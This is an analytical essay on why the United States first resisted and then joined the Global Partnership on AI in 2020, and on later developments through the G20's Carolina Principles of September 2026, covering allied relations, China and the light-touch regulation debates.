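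The White House also said that "Europe and our allies should avoid heavy handed innovation-killing models", in a statement quoted in Reuters' *White House proposes regulatory principles to govern AI use*. VentureBeat's *White House urges federal agencies and European allies to avoid overregulation* quotes a longer version, which adds that they should "consider a similar regulatory approach". The White House argued that the best way to counter authoritarian uses of AI was for America and its partners to remain "the global hubs of innovation".

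Both governments said they wanted to stop China's use of AI from spreading, but O thought that democracies needed common rules, while the White House thought that they needed to stay ahead technologically. Technological leadership does not by itself prevent a democratic government from using AI to watch its own citizens, which was O's example, and Vought's draft did not cover the federal government's own use of AI.

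### Allied unity on American terms

Kratsios asked the allies to unite while his office refused to join a project that two of them had designed and most of the others supported. According to the advocacy site Digital Liberty, he warned in early 2020 that the "balkanization" of American and European AI rules gave China an opening. If diverging rules were the danger, a forum for comparing the allies' approaches would seem to be part of the remedy.

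The two positions are compatible if unity meant that the allies should move towards the American approach. The White House expressed this view when it asked them to consider similar regulation. On that view, a body that might move them towards the French approach would have been worse than no body. Holding out may also have given the United States some leverage over GPAI's design. But the other governments were preparing to go ahead, and the United States would have had less influence over the result from outside.

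In *Industries of the Future*, his written testimony to a Senate committee on 15 January, Kratsios (2020) named "light-touch regulation" and "international engagement" as two of the four pillars of US technology policy. As evidence of engagement on AI, he cited the OECD and G20 principles and collaboration with the G7. He did not mention the Global Partnership on AI, the G7 project that his government was refusing to join.

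Several American critics thought the administration was doing too little with its allies. In *Agile Alliances* (February 2020), Imbrie, Fedasiuk and colleagues at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology wrote that the United States "lacks a strategic approach" to cooperating with them on AI. They recommended that it lead an effort to set international rules of conduct, which was more ambitious than anything in GPAI's mandate. They suggested doing this through the OECD, the European Union and several other organisations, but did not list GPAI. Susan Aaronson of George Washington University was harsher. In *America's uneven approach to AI and its consequences* (2020), she gave the administration credit for the OECD principles but called its overall approach "nationalistic, protectionist, and insular". She cited proposed export controls and visa restrictions, and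 said it had alienated close scientific partners, including Canada and France.

Other critics focused on domestic policy. Knight (2020), in *White House Favors a Light Touch in Regulating AI*, warned that the January principles might deter regulation that many people thought was increasingly necessary. Michael Bennet, a Democratic senator from Colorado, responded to the principles with a letter to Kratsios. *Bennet Criticizes Trump Administration's Lack of Seriousness to Secure U.S. Leadership* (Office of Senator Michael Bennet, 2020) summarised his complaint as an "inadequate commitment" to American competitiveness in AI, which was the goal the administration gave for keeping regulation light.

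## Why the United States joined in May 2020, and what followed

The United States agreed to join GPAI in the last week of May 2020, less than five months after Lynne Parker told WIRED that the partnership could be too heavy-handed. Kratsios announced the decision in a Wall Street Journal article on 27 May and defended it in interviews with Bloomberg, Fox News and the Associated Press. On 28 May he and Kelvin Droegemeier, the director of OSTP, led an online meeting of the G7 science and technology ministers, who agreed to launch GPAI. It formally began on 15 June.

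In their declaration of 28 May, published by the G7 (2020), the ministers listed the launch of GPAI among the things they intended to do, and Kratsios told Fox News the same day that it was still several weeks away. Some reports nevertheless give 28 May as the date of the formal launch, including Global Government Forum's *US abandons boycott of global AI partnership* (2020). The declaration was mainly about the pandemic, and GPAI took up one paragraph among others on medical research, data sharing, supercomputers and broadband. The ministers credited the idea to the Canadian and French chairmanships and asked that GPAI's first work include the response to COVID-19.

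### Members and structure at the launch

GPAI had 15 founding members: Australia, Canada, France, Germany, India, Italy, Japan, Mexico, New Zealand, Singapore, Slovenia, South Korea, the United Kingdom, the United States and the European Union. Of the countries, only India and Singapore were outside the OECD. All 15 members promised in their *Joint statement from founding members of the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence* (2020) to support AI that respects human rights and "our shared democratic values, as elaborated in the OECD Recommendation on AI".

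A council of ministers or their deputies made the final decisions, including on who could join. Below it, a steering committee drew up work plans, and a plenary of experts met once a year. The experts worked in the four groups from the 2019 plan. According to GPAI's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2021), the steering committee had five government representatives and six from outside government, and the plenary had 100 to 150 experts. The experts served as individuals, and GPAI expected each of them to volunteer about six to eight hours a month.

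The OECD in Paris hosted the secretariat, which supported the council and the steering committee. Two research centres supported the experts. The one in Montreal handled responsible AI and data governance, and the one in Paris, at the research institute Inria, handled the future of work, and innovation and commercialisation. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian pioneer of deep learning, agreed to co-chair the group on responsible AI. Science|Business' *Global artificial intelligence research council launches* noted that the 14 members other than Canada had yet to reveal their financial contributions.

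### The case Kratsios made

In his Wall Street Journal article, *Artificial Intelligence Can Serve Democracy* (2020), Kratsios wrote that authoritarian regimes were twisting AI "to violate rights". He said the Chinese Communist Party was reportedly using the technology to find and punish people who criticised its response to the pandemic. He accused the party of introducing "a type of coronavirus social-credit score", with colour codes that determined who could go out and who had to quarantine.

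Bloomberg's *U.S. Will Join G-7 AI Pact, Citing Threat From China* (2020) describes the same system more neutrally, as a colour-coded health score. China's social credit schemes reward or blacklist people and companies for their conduct, whereas the health codes were supposed to reflect the risk of infection. Still, the health code software restricted people's movements automatically, and a democratic government could reasonably worry about that.

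Kratsios's second argument was about technical standards. He wrote that Chinese companies were trying to shape standards for facial recognition and surveillance at the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, and that the United States intended to "push back", according to FedScoop's *The US joined a global AI partnership for coronavirus recovery*. But he told the Associated Press, in an interview republished by the Caribbean news site WIC News, that American negotiators had worked hard to make clear that GPAI "would not be a standard-setting or policy-making body". GPAI therefore could not offer an alternative to the UN agency's standards. Its members could have used it to coordinate their positions before UN meetings, but none of its four working groups was about standards or surveillance.

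He also compared GPAI with American efforts on 5G. In 2019 the United States and 31 other countries met in Prague and agreed on security guidelines that warned about certain kinds of supplier, which most observers took to mean the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE. Kratsios told Bloomberg that the 5G and AI initiatives were both meant to limit Chinese companies' expansion abroad. GPAI's founding statement doesn't mention suppliers, exports or China, so it is hard to see how GPAI would have limited that expansion.

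His last point was that China would be unable to join. He told Fox News that GPAI's members had to follow the OECD principles and that China and its ruling party were "not meeting the standards of those principles".

### Possible reasons for the reversal

Kratsios said the policy changed because the other governments had altered GPAI to meet American objections, and because the pandemic had made China's behaviour a more urgent concern.

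The concessions are hard to find in GPAI's structure. Its main parts were already in the November 2019 plan, which Parker was still objecting to in January. The United States may have won some of them in earlier talks, since Kratsios spoke of "years of negotiation", but they cannot by themselves explain why it changed its position between January and May.

The wording changed more. Under the 2018 mandate, the panel's analysis was supposed to guide AI policy. The 2020 founding statement instead describes research and "applied activities" to bridge the gap between theory and practice, and it credits the OECD with "international AI policy leadership". It also defines GPAI's values by reference to the OECD Recommendation on AI, which the United States had helped to negotiate. This addressed one of the original American concerns, that GPAI would conflict with the OECD's framework.

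These were real concessions, but Canada and France probably gave up little. GPAI had never had the power to make rules, so they could easily promise that it would not make any. Their wording about human rights, diversity and growth remained in the founding statement. The influence of the climate panel, the IPCC, also persisted. In its 2021 FAQ, GPAI described its task as assessing "scientific, technical, and socio-economic information" on AI's impacts and "options for adaptation and mitigation", which closely follows the IPCC's description of its own role. By then Joe Biden was president, so the Trump administration may not have seen that wording.

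The United States chaired the G7 in 2020, which made it awkward to keep holding out. Canada and France were preparing to launch GPAI, which had grown out of the G7, and the United States was the only member opposed to it. Joining let the White House announce GPAI at a meeting it was running, and Kratsios wrote that the chairmanship offered "a critical opportunity" to shape how AI developed. But the United States already held the chair when Parker's objections appeared in January, so the chairmanship helps to explain why it joined at that meeting better than why it changed its position.

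The pandemic gave Kratsios new examples for an argument he had already made about China. He had accused China of "twisting technology" in Lisbon in November 2019, but had not concluded that the United States should join GPAI. Cédric O had also cited Chinese surveillance as a reason for the project when he spoke to WIRED. The United States also did not need GPAI to cooperate with other countries on COVID-19. At the time of the May meeting, the White House announced that its supercomputing consortium for COVID-19 research would share data and resources with a European counterpart, under an arrangement outside GPAI.

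Relations with China were also getting worse. Beijing was imposing a national security law on Hong Kong, and on the day Kratsios's article appeared, Secretary of State Mike Pompeo said the United States could no longer certify the territory as politically autonomous. Bloomberg reported this as background, not as a reason Kratsios had given for joining. The dispute may have influenced how he presented the decision, but negotiations must have been well advanced by then.

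Rémi Quirion, the chief scientist of Quebec, called the news "a bit surprising on the basis of earlier discussions". He thought the speed of AI development in China had convinced the Americans "that it was better to partner than play on its own", as quoted in *G7 science ministers pledge to launch ‘Global AI Partnership’*, which the Dutch government (Rijksoverheid) circulated. Quirion followed the project closely because his province was about to host one of the two centres, but he was guessing at American motives. His explanation also differs from that of Kratsios, who talked mostly about what China did with the technology rather than how fast it was advancing.

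Global Government Forum inferred that American officials feared leaving China too much influence inside GPAI. This is unlikely, because China was not taking part and Kratsios said it could not. Sarah Box of the OECD gave a different explanation, that countries "needed to reach a certain comfort level with the concept".

There appears to be no public record of the White House's internal discussions, so any ranking of these reasons is partly guesswork. The most plausible account is that joining had few remaining drawbacks by the spring of 2020. GPAI had no power over American companies, the OECD was running its secretariat, and the other governments were going ahead anyway. Competition with China then gave the administration, which disliked multilateral agreements, a reason to join that it could defend at home. Kratsios told Bloomberg that the administration had generally been sceptical of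 such agreements, but that this one mattered as a check on China.

### A democratic counter to China?

Kratsios described GPAI as a group of "like-minded democracies", and news reports presented it as a way to counter China. Kratsios's description was mostly accurate in 2020, since nearly all the founding members were established democracies. Singapore, the clearest exception, holds elections, but the same party has governed it since 1959, and the government restricts protest and the press.

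The OECD principles divided countries less clearly than Kratsios suggested. A year earlier, China had supported almost identical principles at the G20, including respect for human rights and democratic values. India and Singapore were not among the 42 countries that signed the OECD Recommendation in May 2019. GPAI later let applicants that had not signed the Recommendation endorse a separate list of principles instead, which was annexed to GPAI's rules.

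China could therefore have offered to sign the required text, but the rest of the procedure, as GPAI described it in 2021, would have kept it out. The steering committee looked at whether an applicant was promoting responsible AI "grounded in human rights" at home and abroad, and the council then decided by a two-thirds majority. Kratsios's remark that China was not meeting the standards makes sense as a judgement of its conduct, and GPAI's members would very likely have agreed with him. But their votes, rather than the principles, would have excluded China, since almost any government was willing to sign the principles.

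GPAI had few ways to "counter" China. It could publish research and run pilot projects on responsible AI, which other countries might prefer to Chinese models, but it could not restrain Chinese companies or set rival standards.

### GPAI's merger with the OECD's AI work

GPAI lasted four years as a separate partnership. At a summit in New Delhi in July 2024, its members and the OECD merged their work on AI. Under the declaration that GPAI (2024) adopted there, all OECD members and all existing GPAI countries take part "on equal footing", keep the GPAI name and use the OECD Recommendation as their basis. The merged partnership began with 44 countries, according to the OECD (2024). The six non-OECD countries were Argentina, Brazil, India, Senegal, Serbia and Singapore.

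The merger gives some support to Parker's objection of January 2020 that GPAI would duplicate the OECD's work. Canada and France had tried to prevent duplication by giving the OECD the secretariat, but four years later the members decided to run a single programme. GPAI did bring the OECD a forum it had lacked, where India and other non-members had an equal place.

Malta and Saudi Arabia joined GPAI in February 2026, bringing its membership to 46. Saudi Arabia is an absolute monarchy, so GPAI can no longer be described as a group of democracies. The United States could presumably have objected, since it belongs to GPAI as an OECD member and the 2024 declaration requires consensus for new members.

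GPAI's council last met in New Delhi on 20 February 2026, with ministers from Singapore and South Korea as co-chairs. The work plan in the co-chairs' summary, published by GPAI (2026), is mostly about information and practical tools. It includes tracking national AI policies, collecting live data on computing capacity and investment, studying AI agents, and writing a policy toolkit for countries inside and outside the partnership. GPAI also wants more companies to report on how they follow the Hiroshima code of conduct, a voluntary G7 code for developers of advanced AI. It now has a third expert centre, in Tokyo, in addition to those in Montreal and Paris.

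The United States continued to participate after Trump returned to office in January 2025. In June 2025 the G7 leaders named GPAI as a partner in a plan to help smaller companies adopt AI. The plan is close to the emphasis on commercialisation that Kratsios had asked for, though it does little to check China.

### American opposition to global AI governance

The second Trump administration has been much more hostile to new international commitments on AI. At France's AI summit in Paris in February 2025, Vice President JD Vance warned against paralysing the technology with regulation. The United States and the United Kingdom refused to sign the closing statement, which promised to keep AI "open, inclusive, transparent, ethical, safe, secure and trustworthy" and to strengthen international coordination of AI governance. The signatories included Canada, Japan, India and China, according to ITPro's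 *UK and US reject Paris AI summit agreement*.

In 2020 Kratsios had presented a choice between democracies that shared American values and an authoritarian China. In Paris, China signed the statement alongside most of the democracies that had founded GPAI. The United States did not sign, even though the statement was not legally binding, just as it had declined to support the nonbinding Christchurch Call in 2019.

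In September 2025 Kratsios, by then the director of OSTP, told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected attempts by international bodies to take central control of AI. A year later the administration took the same position to the G20, which the United States was chairing. Before a ministerial meeting in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, a White House official said that Washington would ask members not to create new institutions for governing AI (Stan, 2026, *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything*). Canada signalled that it would argue for balancing innovation with public trust and safety.

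### The Carolina Principles of September 2026

Kratsios and the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, hosted the meeting on 1 and 2 September. It produced the Carolina Principles for Emerging Technologies, a non-binding text that the G20 leaders were due to adopt formally at their summit in Florida in December.

In the official text, the G20's *The Carolina Principles for Emerging Technologies* (2026), ministers agreed to apply existing rules for each sector "where appropriate", to limit new regulation to gaps that existing law cannot cover, and to consider the cost of delaying a technology. A government that follows these principles will have less reason to set up an AI regulator, but it remains free to do so. The text does not call on countries to avoid creating new regulatory bodies for AI, although The Star's *US strikes light-touch AI regulation accord with G20 members* (2026), a Bloomberg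 report, said that it did. The ministers also called on members to "preserve national sovereignty" in governing new technologies, "while allowing for engagement in international discussions".

The Carolina Principles cover emerging technologies in general, from research funding to public procurement, and mention neither AI nor the G20 AI Principles of 2019. Two accompanying documents do mention the 2019 principles. In their main statement, the G20 ministers "acknowledge the G20's previous work on AI, including the G20 AI Principles", and the AI Prosperity Objectives, a list of aims for training workers, contain a similar line (G20, 2026). The earlier principles therefore still have some standing, although "acknowledge" is weaker than "supports", the word used in 2019.

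The two sets of principles differ most on values. The Carolina Principles have no equivalent of the 2019 passage on the rule of law, human rights and democratic values, and refer only to members' existing "commitments to fundamental freedoms". They include advice similar to the OECD's recommendations to governments, such as investing in research, allowing controlled testing, and reviewing and adapting regulation. The G20 had only taken note of those recommendations in 2019. In 2026 its ministers said they "support" the new text, which consists almost entirely of advice to governments. This was a success for Kratsios, who had emphasised the same parts of the OECD Recommendation in his Paris speech seven years earlier.

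Lutnick said that every G20 country, including China and Russia, had endorsed the principles. However, the text is written only on behalf of the ministers "who assembled in Chapel Hill", and Trump had announced in November 2025 that he would not invite South Africa to the 2026 G20. China's vice commerce minister, Jiang Chenghua, did attend and argued for a global system of AI governance, with the United Nations as the main channel for setting standards, the Chinese outlet Yicai reported.

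China thus accepted the American text while continuing to promote the kind of global governance that the United States had come to oppose. It could do both because the principles leave each government to make its own policy. Kratsios said at the opening session that adopting the principles did not mean harmonising legal systems or standardising regulators, according to Gökkoyun (2026) in *ABD'den G20 üyelerine teknolojide "ortak ilke" çağrısı*.
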